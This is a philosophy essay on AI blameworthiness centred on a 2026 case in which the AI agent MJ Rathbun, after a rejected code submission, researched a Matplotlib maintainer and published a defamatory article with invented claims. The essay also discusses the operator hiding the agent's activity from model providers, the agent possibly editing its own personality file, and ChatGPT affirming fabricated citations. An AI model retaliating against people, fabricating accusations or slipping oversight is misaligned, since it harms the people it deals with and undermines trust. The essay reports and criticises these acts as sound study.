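# Can an AI system be blamed, and does reprogramming it address the wrong?

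## What it means to blame an agent, and how AI systems are built and changed

Philosophers of moral responsibility study when it is appropriate to praise or blame an agent for an action. For most of the field's history, they dealt mainly with adult humans, and their hard cases were young children, people with delusions, and institutions such as companies and states. Computer programs that act without a person approving each step are now a hard case too. When such a program does something that would be wrong if a person did it, people disagree about whether the program deserves blame, whether changing it adequately addresses the wrong, and which humans must answer for it. An incident in February 2026 raised all of these disputes and left an unusually full public record.

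### The Matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteer maintainers decide which changes go into its code. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, turned down a change from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the refusal was routine, because the maintainers accept new code only if a human who understands it vouches for it. In a follow-up post, he added that he had written up the task himself as an exercise for newcomers, and that the maintainers later judged the proposed speed-up too fragile to accept from anybody.

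The agent went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published an article of about 1,100 words on its own website. The article accused him of prejudice, attributed the refusal to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. A second post under the agent's name, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), reads like a work log. Under the heading "Counterattack", it lists writing a "scathing" article and creating a permanent public record. The lessons at the end include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

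Several parties helped make this agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software by the developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and works with any language model, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), so whoever sets it up chooses the model. Six days after the attack, Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously and said they had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. They called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. After that, their messages were five or ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to reply without asking them. Shambaugh reports that the operator denied directing the attack or reading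 it in advance. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it only "you should act more professional".

The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent could rewrite. The file opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" and then recommended having strong opinions, calling things out and not standing down. It also included "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information, under the title "The Only Real Rule". The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines were added or changed, so the agent may have written them.

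The agent apologised in a post of its own. Shambaugh places the code request, the attack and the apology within one unbroken stretch of 59 hours. In the apology, quoted by Gizmodo, the agent promised to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". But the attack stayed online, and the agent was still sending code to other projects, according to a passage by Shambaugh quoted in The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The operator also apologised, but conditionally: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports those words and notes that nobody knows why the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account then went quiet.

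All of this depends heavily on an anonymous person's word. Nobody outside has seen logs of what passed between the operator and the agent, and the operator could have made up the personality file. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. He supports the first possibility by citing activity at regular intervals day and night, long posts that appeared too fast for a human writer, and a prose style quite unlike the operator's. These are the injured party's guesses, though he lists the evidence against his own view at some length. He also thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, since defamation that is easy to produce and impossible to trace is bad either way. But it matters a great deal for blame. If the operator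 ordered the attack, this is an ordinary case of one person defaming another, using an AI system to do it. In the more likely case, nobody asked for the attack, and the ordinary ideas about blame are harder to apply.

### Cause, blame and liability

"Responsible" can mean only that something made a difference to what happened. A frost is responsible for a burst pipe in this causal sense, but nobody resents the frost. Rathbun's article damaged Shambaugh's name, and the causes of that article include the operator's settings, Steinberger's software, the companies' models and Shambaugh's own decision to close the request. Even a complete list of causes would not settle whom to blame.

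Moral responsibility here means blameworthiness. An agent is blameworthy if blame would be fitting, even if nobody blames it and nothing would be gained by doing so. Legal responsibility determines whom a court or regulator may punish or order to pay, and either kind of responsibility can exist without the other. A firm may owe compensation for an accident that its driver caused, although its managers did nothing wrong. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend out of spite deserves blame but usually owes nothing in law. Religious traditions also have the category of sin, which is wrongdoing understood as an offence against God.

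Philosophers usually set three conditions for moral responsibility: agency, control and knowledge. Agency means the candidate did something, not merely had something happen to it. For moral blame, it must also be a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold to moral standards. Control means the agent could govern what it did. Knowledge means it knew at least what it was doing and the features that made the act wrong. The control and knowledge conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance make an act involuntary.

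The operator does rather badly on this test. They could have stopped the agent at any time, and not knowing what it was about to publish is a poor defence because they had arranged not to know. The agent is harder to judge. It pursued a goal through several steps, and nothing visible in the record forced it to attack rather than move on to another project. Its work log mentions that the public record is permanent, so in some sense it considered the consequences. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of goal-directed behaviour is the agency that morality requires, and whether producing text about consequences amounts to knowing them.

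Moral responsibility has more than one sense, even for human beings. In the 1990s the American philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two, attributability and accountability, and David Shoemaker later argued for a third, answerability. Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, sets out Shoemaker's scheme and applies it to machines. An act is attributable to someone if it shows something about their character or values. Someone is answerable for an act if others can properly ask for their reasons and expect them to defend those reasons. Someone is accountable for an act if resentment, sanction or a demand for amends is a fitting response.

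A girl who smashes her brother's toy because their father praised him becomes responsible in each of these ways as she grows up. At three, the act already shows her jealousy, so it is attributable to her, but asking her to justify it is pointless. At seven, she can say why she did it, and her father can explain why that was a bad reason. He would still be wrong to resent her as he would an adult, because she only dimly grasps what the loss was like for her brother. At seventeen, she is accountable, which means her brother can fairly hold it against her and expect her to replace the toy.

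Wilby suggests that an AI system might combine the senses of responsibility differently from a child. If a system were sensitive to harm and could deliberate about means, but had no ends of its own, it might be answerable and accountable even though its acts were not attributable to it. Those conditions are demanding, and Rathbun does not fit them well. It could evidently choose means, but it seems to have lacked sensitivity to harm, or at least that sensitivity did not determine the outcome. Its ends came from a file that someone else began and that the agent may have extended. A verdict on one sense of responsibility therefore does not automatically apply to the others.

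### Resentment, management and two ways of being let off

Much of the modern debate starts from "Freedom and Resentment", a 1962 lecture by the English philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson began with what people feel when they deal with each other directly, such as gratitude, resentment, hurt and forgiveness, which he called the reactive attitudes. They respond to an act's quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that it expresses. In Wilby's example, one person sullenly shoves another in the back. The shove expresses disregard and the victim resents it. That resentment ought to prompt remorse in the person who shoved, and genuine remorse makes forgiveness possible.

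Strawson argued that the practice of holding people responsible comes first, and that to be responsible is to be a proper participant in it. This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which people must first establish that someone is responsible, perhaps by finding that the person has free will, before they are entitled to resent what the person did. Believing that physical causes determine all human conduct therefore does not dissolve resentment, because a contemptuous shove is contemptuous whatever caused the contempt. Wilby argues that a machine is likewise not excused merely because its physical workings determine what it does, since the same may be true of people. Whether it can be blamed depends instead on whether it can take part in the practice, and in particular on whether its acts express regard or disregard for anyone. Wilby thinks that some AI systems could qualify in some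 circumstances.

Strawson contrasted this participant attitude with the objective attitude, which sees someone as a problem to manage, treat or control. The objective attitude can include pity, but not resentment or forgiveness. Reprogramming an AI system takes this attitude, as when someone opens SOUL.md and deletes the line about not standing down in order to manage Rathbun. Asking Rathbun to apologise treats it as a participant, even if the request is insincere.

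People took both attitudes to Rathbun. Shambaugh wrote that watching such agents get angry was "almost endearing", that the appropriate emotion was terror, and that somebody should turn this one off, none of which is resentment of the agent. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where readers had been linked directly to its blog. Those readers took up its grievance as they might a human contributor's. This is good evidence that a language model can provoke reactive attitudes in people, but it is no evidence that those attitudes are fitting.

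In Strawson's framework, an agent can also escape blame through an excuse or an exemption. An excuse clears the agent of one act. A man who misses an appointment because his train was late has an excuse, but he may still be blamed if he misses the next one without a good reason. An exemption places the agent outside blame altogether, either temporarily or permanently. Strawson's examples include people under a delusion about what is happening around them and people who lack any capacity for moral feeling. Young children have a partial exemption that gradually ends as they grow up.

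Rathbun's own writings contain both kinds of plea. Its promise to read project policies more carefully is an excuse from ignorance, though ignorance of the policy might explain the code request but hardly the attack. Later, in a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent argued that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas "I can only operate within the parameters I was given." That comes close to a claim of exemption. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against putting much stock in it. That seems right, because a language model can produce either plea on request, so the wording is poor evidence of which one is true. If Rathbun only had an excuse, it could still be blamed for a future attack for which it had none, but if it is exempt, blame will never fit as long as it remains the kind of thing it is, and the only sensible response is to manage it.

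### Where an agent's dispositions come from

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. A program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The model becomes an agent when software such as OpenClaw treats some of its output as commands (to search for something, run a program or publish a page) and returns the results to it as more text.

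The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, most of it written by people. At each point they compare the model's prediction with the token that came next, calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would have made that token more probable, and adjust the weight slightly in that direction. After trillions of these comparisons, the model can continue almost any kind of writing, from a technical explanation to a tirade by a contributor who feels wronged, but it does not yet have a settled character.

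Developers narrow a model's range of behavior by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, typically of the conduct they want. The arithmetic is much the same as in the earlier training. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task and receives a score from human raters, a second model that imitates such raters, or an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Because developers need only a way of scoring, not a correct answer, a model can pick up any habit that happens to raise the score, including ones nobody wanted or foresaw.

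Instructions come last and do not change the weights. They are text that the model reads before it starts work, and they affect its behaviour because earlier training made it inclined to follow such text. OpenClaw assembles its instructions afresh each time it starts, as *Agents Unleashed* describes, and keeps a persistent memory in plain files. One file holds information about the user, another the agent's identity, and SOUL.md the rules for its behaviour. Rathbun's copy contained a reminder that the agent wakes fresh each session and that the files are its memory. Mostly text, then, carried over from one session to the next. The weights changed too, because the operator kept switching models. Anyone who wants to blame "the agent" therefore has to say whether they mean the files, one of the models, or the whole arrangement while it was running.

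Nobody has established which layer the attack came from. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the personality file was. It described a role in plain English and contained no jailbreaks, the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. Its one real rule was not to be an asshole. Some of the explanation must then lie in how the model, as trained by a company, balanced that rule against the instruction to "call things out". So the developers' work is part of the explanation even though, on the most likely account, no developer or operator chose the act.

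### Four ways to change an agent

Reprogramming, in the broad sense of any change that others make to a system to alter its conduct, covers some very different operations.

The shallowest change is a filter, a separate program that checks the model's output and blocks some of it without changing the model's dispositions. With a good filter, Rathbun might have written the same attack, but nobody would have read it.

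Giving an agent new instructions changes it a little more deeply. Rathbun's operator tried this with the remark about acting more professionally and, if the agent's later comment is accurate, with advice to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens on arguments. Instructions work only to the extent that the model follows them, and anyone with access to the file can reverse them in seconds.

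Fine-tuning a finished model changes its weights, so the new disposition can persist regardless of what the instruction file contains. It can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or to a service that adjusts them for customers, and an operator who rents a commercial model has only the access the company allows.

The last option is replacement, in which a different model takes over the old name and files. Rathbun's operator had been doing this all along, for reasons unrelated to Rathbun's conduct.

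The agent also asked in its comment what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. This operator could have required approval before anything went online, chosen a more cautious model, or switched the machine off. None of these measures needs the agent's agreement, which strains the comparison with people. A filter is something like a gag, new instructions are like a telling-off, and replacement is like hiring somebody else, but fine-tuning has no everyday human counterpart. Parents and teachers also shape character, but they cannot adjust a person's disposition directly, without that person taking any part.

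### What the case leaves open

Rathbun did something that would be plainly wrong if a person did it, and as far as anyone can tell, no one ordered it to. If Rathbun is itself exempt from blame in Strawson's sense, it presumably lacks something that blame requires. Philosophers disagree about what that is and whether every possible machine must lack it.

Suppose someone had fine-tuned Rathbun so thoroughly that it would never attack anyone again. Shambaugh and other maintainers would be safer, but it is less clear that the change would settle the wrong. People generally look for repentance from a human wrongdoer, which means that the wrongdoer turns away from the wrong themselves, and in this case other people would have made the change.

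*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines whether anyone else can be held to account in this case. It sets out 20 questions for detecting arrangements in which nobody is available who could explain the conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. This is an institutional notion of accountability, narrower than the moral sense above. Applied to OpenClaw, the questions identified 17 of the 20 warning conditions. In the Matplotlib incident, the only identifiable actor was the agent, which operated under a human-sounding name while the human behind it stayed hidden. The analysis rests on three public documents, one of them Shambaugh's own report, so it does not independently confirm the facts. The paper argues that as long as such an arrangement persists, its structure prevents anyone from being held to account, however much effort is made.

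Some philosophers call a harm of this kind a responsibility gap, since someone seems to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for it. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist suspects "responsibility laundering", in which people point to the machine to avoid giving an answer they owe. That suspicion is easy to share here, because the operator set the agent loose, told it not to ask, left it running for six days and never gave a name. It is less clear what the companies that trained the models owe Shambaugh, or what Steinberger owes for giving the software away.

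## The case that no machine can be blamed

Anyone who would exempt Rathbun from blame has to name something that blameworthy agents have and Rathbun lacks. People who would exempt all AI systems disagree about what is missing. Some hold that a machine's words mean nothing to it, others that it feels nothing, that nobody can punish it, or that its design leaves no room for norms. The arguments also differ in scope, because a good reason to exempt the language models of 2026 may not apply to later systems.

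### Meaning and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues from what commitment requires. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, is writing about transformers, the network design behind most language models. The argument runs:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker, and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
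3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility needs.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither such thoughts nor that capacity.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The argument depends largely on what it means for a thought to be about something. Someone who looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog in it has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that wrongly reads 22°C has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the number means a temperature only to the people who read it. Keshet calls the first kind of aboutness intrinsic and the second derived, and says language models have the derived kind. Commitment requires the intrinsic kind. A person who intends to keep a promise knows what would count as keeping it and can later admit to having broken it. A person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure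 has committed to nothing, and people don't usually blame them.

Keshet supports the claim about transformers with two arguments. The first is that training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, so the model handles symbols that connect only to other symbols. This objection goes back to the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. The second is that the program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result. This holds even though the same prompt can lead to different answers, which looks a little like choosing.

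That last point is right, and it refutes a bad defence of machine freedom, but it shows little else. An operator can remove the randomness by having the program take the most probable token every time, and this doesn't make the model any more or less of a chooser. A single token is also the wrong place to look for a decision. If Rathbun decided anything, it decided to research and publish an article, which took thousands of tokens, much as a person doesn't decide to write a letter at any one keystroke.

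The same reasoning might also exempt people. In principle, a neuroscientist could describe a brain as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with some noise at the synapses, without mentioning promises, reasons or ownership. If such a description were enough to show that a system means nothing by what it does, nobody would ever have meant anything. Keshet can't reply that the mind is non-physical, having stayed neutral on that question and allowed that intrinsic aboutness may have a physical basis. Keshet therefore needs another way to distinguish brains from models.

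The best candidate is contact with the world. A child learns the word "dog" by encountering dogs, while a language model learns it from text about them. Keshet extends this argument to models that also take in images and sound, citing evidence that they rely heavily on text and hallucinate as a result. But a system with poor contact with the world still has some. Rathbun sent code to real projects and got real replies. This contact was limited and mostly consisted of more text, but it suggests that a system's connection to the world is a matter of degree, which Keshet's conclusion doesn't allow for.

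Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in it, which is true of pretraining. But in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own sampled attempts, so some of its dispositions come from how those attempts turned out. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which comes from a school of thought that traces norms to an agent's own autonomy, grants that reinforcement learning builds evaluation into what the system does. It objects that the standard still comes from outside, through the reward function, the rule that turns behaviour into a score. This objection is more careful than Keshet's, but it changes the question from whether a model can mean anything to where its standards come from.

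Keshet also replies to several objections, not always convincingly. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or anything else. Keshet answers that matching human input and output does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This is a better reply to behaviourists, because functionalists care about how a system works inside. Compatibilists hold that an agent can be free even if causes determine everything it does, provided it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts that standard but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. That contrast is doubtful, because a system might respond to reasons through statistics, as people do through neurons.

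Keshet also observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, and that neither statement has any authority for the model. This point is harder to answer. People are inconsistent too, but we can hold a person to what they said last week. Whether we can do that with an AI system depends partly on its memory and consistency, which engineers can measure and improve. Keshet's argument is most useful as a challenge to defenders of machine responsibility to explain what would make a model's words mean something to the model. They should be able to explain this, although nobody has a settled explanation for brains either.

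### Feeling

The better-known argument is based on consciousness, and a strong version goes like this. An agent can deserve blame for cruelty only if it can grasp what is wrong with cruelty and care about it. Cruelty is wrong largely because of how it feels to the victim, and a being that has never felt anything can neither grasp that nor care. AI systems feel nothing, so nobody can rightly blame them for cruelty or for other acts that are wrong because they make people suffer.

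Several philosophers have defended parts of this case. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) briefly mentions two of them. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies", unable to respond to reasons or govern themselves because they are not sentient. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that works just as a human does but has no experiences. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling any pain.

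Semler disagrees with Véliz and argues that moral agency doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. On Semler's view, moral agency does require access consciousness, but a zombie would have that, because it only means that information is available to a system's memory and reasoning. Moral agency also seems to need four capacities: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that a being could have each of them without feeling anything.

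On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler uses everyday examples to argue that these states need not involve any feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and uses that belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but holding it does not feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but she need not feel any longing for it. Ambre intends to raise her arm, and though the arm may feel heavy, that feeling is distinct from her intention.

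Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious people, so these examples don't show that a mind without any feeling could have the same states. A state that can go unfelt in a conscious person might still depend on that person feeling other things. Semler's partial answer is that the main theories of belief define it by internal representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, and none of them mentions feeling. Someone who thinks that unfelt beliefs depend on felt experience elsewhere in the mind therefore needs to explain the dependence.

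Moral concepts are a harder case. Toddlers can act, but they are not yet moral agents, partly because they lack these concepts. Semler counts a being as having a concept if it can use the concept appropriately, by a fairly demanding standard. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A moral agent should at least be able to tell moral rules from mere conventions. Concepts like equality or democracy don't seem to involve feeling, but it is hard to see how someone who had never felt anything could understand the word "pain".

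Still, people often understand wrongs they have never experienced. Someone who has never lost a close relative can see why it is cruel to mock a widow at a funeral, and can explain it well enough to stop somebody else from doing it. That person has presumably been sad about something, so the example doesn't show that a being with no feelings could understand the wrong. But it does suggest that understanding a wrong depends less on having felt the particular harm than on knowing what the harm does to people and why they mind. Semler concludes that neither responding to moral reasons nor moral understanding requires consciousness.

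The argument from feeling is strongest when applied to caring, because a being might know all about grief and treat it as one more fact. Semler rejects the claim that moral motivation requires consciousness, but many people will find this the least comfortable step. Zombies don't care if caring means feeling concern, but they could if it means reliably giving weight to other people's interests, even when this hinders their own goals. Whether blame requires felt concern is a question about quality of will, and depends on whether an act can express ill will or indifference that nobody feels.

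Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, treats states and other formal organisations as moral agents in their own right because they can deliberate and act on the result, and criticises judging a state's agency by how closely it resembles a person, including whether it is conscious. If a company can be to blame without having feelings of its own, blame doesn't always require feeling. Semler puts little weight on this argument because companies consist of conscious people, who may supply what moral agency needs. No one has a clear example of a moral agent that involves no consciousness at all.

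None of this helps Rathbun much. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that machines could deserve blame, but that existing AI systems don't, for other reasons. They have no mental states, so they can't act intentionally, and they have only minimal moral competence. Semler also separates agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them, and finds that current systems fall well short of being either. Semler thinks that even a machine that did qualify as a moral agent could not play certain roles in the moral community if it felt nothing.

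### Punishment and suffering

In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime. He argued that the machine could not be, because holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, punishment has to make its target suffer, and machines cannot suffer. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum raised a similar worry in 1992 when he considered whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, though he noted that the law already punishes companies.

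The premise about suffering is plausible for ordinary punishment. Unplugging a machine that doesn't mind may protect people, but it is an odd penalty. A fine punishes only an offender who owns something and would miss it. One commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* adds that language models cannot make amends, that nobody can compel them to do anything, and that they do not persist as one coherent thing.

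But people often blame those they can't punish. They blame dictators who died peacefully, partly because those dictators were never punished. A murderer who escapes to a country with no extradition treaty is still to blame for the murder. So the fact that nobody can punish Rathbun doesn't settle whether its attack was blameworthy.

Sparrow's defenders could answer that the dictator was at least the kind of being that can suffer, and that blame aims at guilt, which is painful. Blaming something that could never feel guilty would then be pointless. This is a better argument, but it depends on whether the agent can feel remorse rather than on suffering as a penalty, so the dispute returns to consciousness.

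In the three-way scheme that Wilby takes from Shoemaker, an act might still be attributable to a machine that cannot suffer, and the machine might still be answerable for its reasons, even if no sanction could affect it. Accountability would lose sanction but perhaps not the demand for amends. The commenter dismisses amends too quickly, since an agent that controls a website can take down an article and publish a correction. Rathbun left its article up, but not because it couldn't suffer. Someone who believes that victims are owed the wrongdoer's suffering will find a machine unsatisfying. That is a reason to look for a human who can answer for the harm, and who may be to blame too, but it has little bearing on whether the machine is to blame.

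### Can an optimiser follow a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets consciousness aside and looks only at how a system controls what it does. Its target is the language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores come from a second model that imitates human raters. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, never as costs to weigh against benefits, and must stop when it is about to cross one.
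2. A system whose every step comes from maximising a score can do neither.
3. Language models trained on human feedback are systems of that kind.
4. So norms cannot govern them, and they are instruments, however sophisticated.

Sarma contrasts norms with rules. Engineers can enforce a rule by filtering out a banned phrase, but a norm such as "don't assert what you lack evidence for" applies in situations that nobody listed in advance. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked it whether the cases were real, it replied that they were. On Sarma's account, the system had produced the sort of confident answer that its training rewarded, and had neither lied nor broken down. A human pilot whose instruments contradict each other stops trusting them because continuing is impermissible, but Sarma thinks an autopilot would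 keep calculating.

The claim about maximising can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose each act is scored from 0 to 1 for how well it serves the user, minus 2 if it crosses a boundary. Every act that respects the boundary then scores at least 0, and every act that crosses it scores −1 or less. A system that maximises this score will never knowingly cross the boundary if doing nothing is an option, so maximising a single number can produce an absolute prohibition.

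This fails when the system is uncertain whether an act crosses the boundary. If an act has a probability *p* of crossing it, its expected score is *b* − *kp*. An act that serves the user perfectly then beats doing nothing whenever *p* is below 1/*k*, which is 50% for *k* = 2 and 1% for *k* = 100. No finite penalty removes this trade-off. Sarma rejects an infinite penalty as mathematically unstable. It would also be useless, because every act with any risk would score minus infinity and the system could not rank them. The argument therefore has some force, but absolute boundaries are difficult for any agent that has to act without being certain. Anyone who drives to work accepts a small chance of killing a pedestrian, and nobody infers that the norm against killing doesn't apply to drivers.

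Sarma would say that this misses the difference between stopping because stopping scores best and stopping because going on is forbidden. Perhaps it does, but it is unclear that a trained model stops because stopping scores best. Training adjusts the weights to raise a score, but the finished model normally runs without that score, computing probabilities from fixed weights. Sarma describes the model's outputs as paths through a landscape of rewards, but this describes how training produced the weights. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced some people who refuse bribes and others who die for strangers. Similarly, knowing that a network was optimised for a score does not settle how it works inside. Somebody has to examine the particular network to find out whether it contains anything like an absolute bar, or an alarm that halts it.

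### Responsible autonomy

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure also wants to look at mechanisms, but he starts from brains. His two companion papers appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* on 10 November 2026. In the first, *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026), he argues that free will is a kind of control that animals evolved as they came to live among others whose intentions they could not see. On this view, free will is neither an illusion nor uncaused. He proposes that an agent has free will to the degree that it has six capacities, all of them necessary. Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* illustrates the capacities with a person who finds a wallet while hurrying to work.

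| Capacity | The person with the wallet | An agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Pictures the absent owner discovering the loss | Only reacts to what is in front of it |
| Endogenous drive | Has needs and goals of their own, such as getting to work | Passes on goals from outside |
| Leeway | Thinks of several things to do, including new ones | Has a single option |
| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect and doesn't keep the money | Acts on impulses without evaluating them |
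| Diachronic integrity | Acts in line with a long-standing commitment to honesty | Drops its goals at the first disturbance |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the choice as their own | Can't tell its own acts from other events |

The second paper, Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, turns each capacity into something measurable. In his model, a brain generates possible courses of action, evaluates them before doing anything, and commits to one. For normative self-governance, the value of a possible course is

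(1 − β) × (value for the agent's own bodily needs) + β × (social value),

where β is the weight that the agent gives to others. A floor keeps either side from vanishing. Social value has two parts: how others would respond, including with sanctions, and how they would fare. An agent that counts only the responses is a competent strategist, in Verschure's terms, and becomes prosocial only when the condition of others matters to it directly. Rathbun's log, for what a log is worth, reads like a strategist's. The model then releases an act only if the plan hangs together, the agent's predictions in similar cases have been reliable, and the drive towards the act is strong enough to outweigh the conflict about it.

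This conflicts with Sarma's account, which denies that an agent governed by norms can weigh its boundaries on the same scale as everything else. Verschure's model of a human being weighs them that way. Its thresholds do resemble Sarma's alarm, since they can hold back an act without further judgement, but on Sarma's terms the person in Verschure's model looks like an instrument. At least one of the two accounts is wrong about people. Until we know which, it is risky to exempt machines from blame for lacking a feature that people may also lack.

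The measure of ownership is also fairly simple. An agent counts an act as its own by default, and ownership falls only when the result departs from what the agent intended or predicted. Ownership is complete if the error is within the agent's usual tolerance, and one half if the error is twice the tolerance. Verschure links responsibility to consciousness, but he says its function is to look back over what the agent did and assign credit and blame so that the agent can do better next time. An engineer could try to build a system that does this. Himma and Véliz would presumably object that the system might still feel nothing.

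Verschure proposes a set of tests, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), to find out whether an AI system has the capacities. The tester assumes that the system has none of them, identifies a mechanism that might supply one, disturbs it, and checks whether an internal quantity and then the behaviour change as predicted. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that always obeys a rule. A filter might be blocking its other outputs, or the system might be weighing the rule as it decides, and the tester can tell which only by interfering with the process. This approach is much better than asking the system, because a language model will readily describe an inner struggle. However, a tester who has only the public interface may have to leave a capacity undetermined.

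Verschure concludes that no current system has responsible autonomy. He has also applied his framework to two AI security incidents of 2026, which Science X's report does not name, and found that the systems fell short on at least three of the six capacities. He attributes these shortfalls to the people who built the systems and sees no sign that either system had a will. This is an informed judgement by the framework's inventor, but most of the experimental work has yet to be done. Showing that a machine can't be responsible also doesn't show that a particular developer was, since that depends on what the developer knew and could have prevented.

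The case that no machine can be blamed rests largely on the fact that people supply an AI system's goals and norms and can override them. Noble and Noble, in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, likewise treat agency as more important to responsibility than intelligence. They compare AI with books and databases, which can hold a great deal of intelligence but bear no responsibility. Erskine says that present machines lack "reflexive autonomy", and requires a moral agent to be able to reflect on its acts and evaluate its reasons for them. But humans don't choose their hunger or upbringing either, so having goals from outside can't exempt a machine from blame without an explanation of why its case is different.

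### If a machine met the conditions

Most of these arguments don't rule out a machine that deserves blame. Verschure says explicitly that agency is a biological reality and therefore a technological possibility. A machine that met the standard for all six capacities would be a fit subject of accountability, and because the capacities come in degrees, he should probably also accept that a machine could be partly to blame. Courts would still have to decide separately about legal duties. Erskine also allows that future machines might qualify for blame.

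Sarma would have to concede the most, because the two conditions, absolute boundaries and an alarm that halts the system, are meant to be sufficient as well as necessary, whatever the system is made of. A machine that met both would be a genuine agent even if it felt nothing. The conditions may be too easy to meet, since a lift that doesn't move when overloaded has a limit it doesn't trade away and stops without deliberation. Sarma can reply that the lift follows a rule and not a norm. But then the two conditions are not sufficient, and Sarma, like Keshet, needs to explain what makes a boundary mean something to the system that keeps it.

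Keshet's conclusion covers transformers and similar systems, so it might not apply to a different design. But Keshet offers no test for intrinsic meaning apart from arguments about architecture and training, so a system could have it without anyone being able to show that it did.

Those who think blame requires consciousness would have to consider a sentient machine a candidate for blame, but sentience alone would not be enough, since mice feel pain and nobody thinks they do wrong. Consciousness could rule out machines permanently only if no machine could ever be conscious, which is a separate claim and needs its own defence. Under Sparrow's argument, people could punish a machine that could suffer. Anyone who thinks punishment makes responsibility possible would then have some reason to want engineers to build machines that suffer, and most people would rather reject that view of responsibility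 than accept this consequence.

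## The case that some machines can be blameworthy

Blaming somebody can consist of judging that they acted cruelly, thinking worse of them for it, and disapproving. It need not involve resenting them or wanting them to suffer. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems that exist now or probably will soon, such as self-driving cars and healthcare robots, are fitting targets for this sort of blame. They don't claim that these systems feel anything.

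### A taxi driver and a robot taxi

Suppose Babila steps on your foot because she wants to hurt you, and Abegail steps on it because someone pushed her. The pain is the same, but you learn something about the person only in Babila's case. Altehenger and colleagues call the fitting response to Babila "attributability blame". It means disapproving of the act and making a negative moral judgement of the agent based on it. It does not include anger or resentment.

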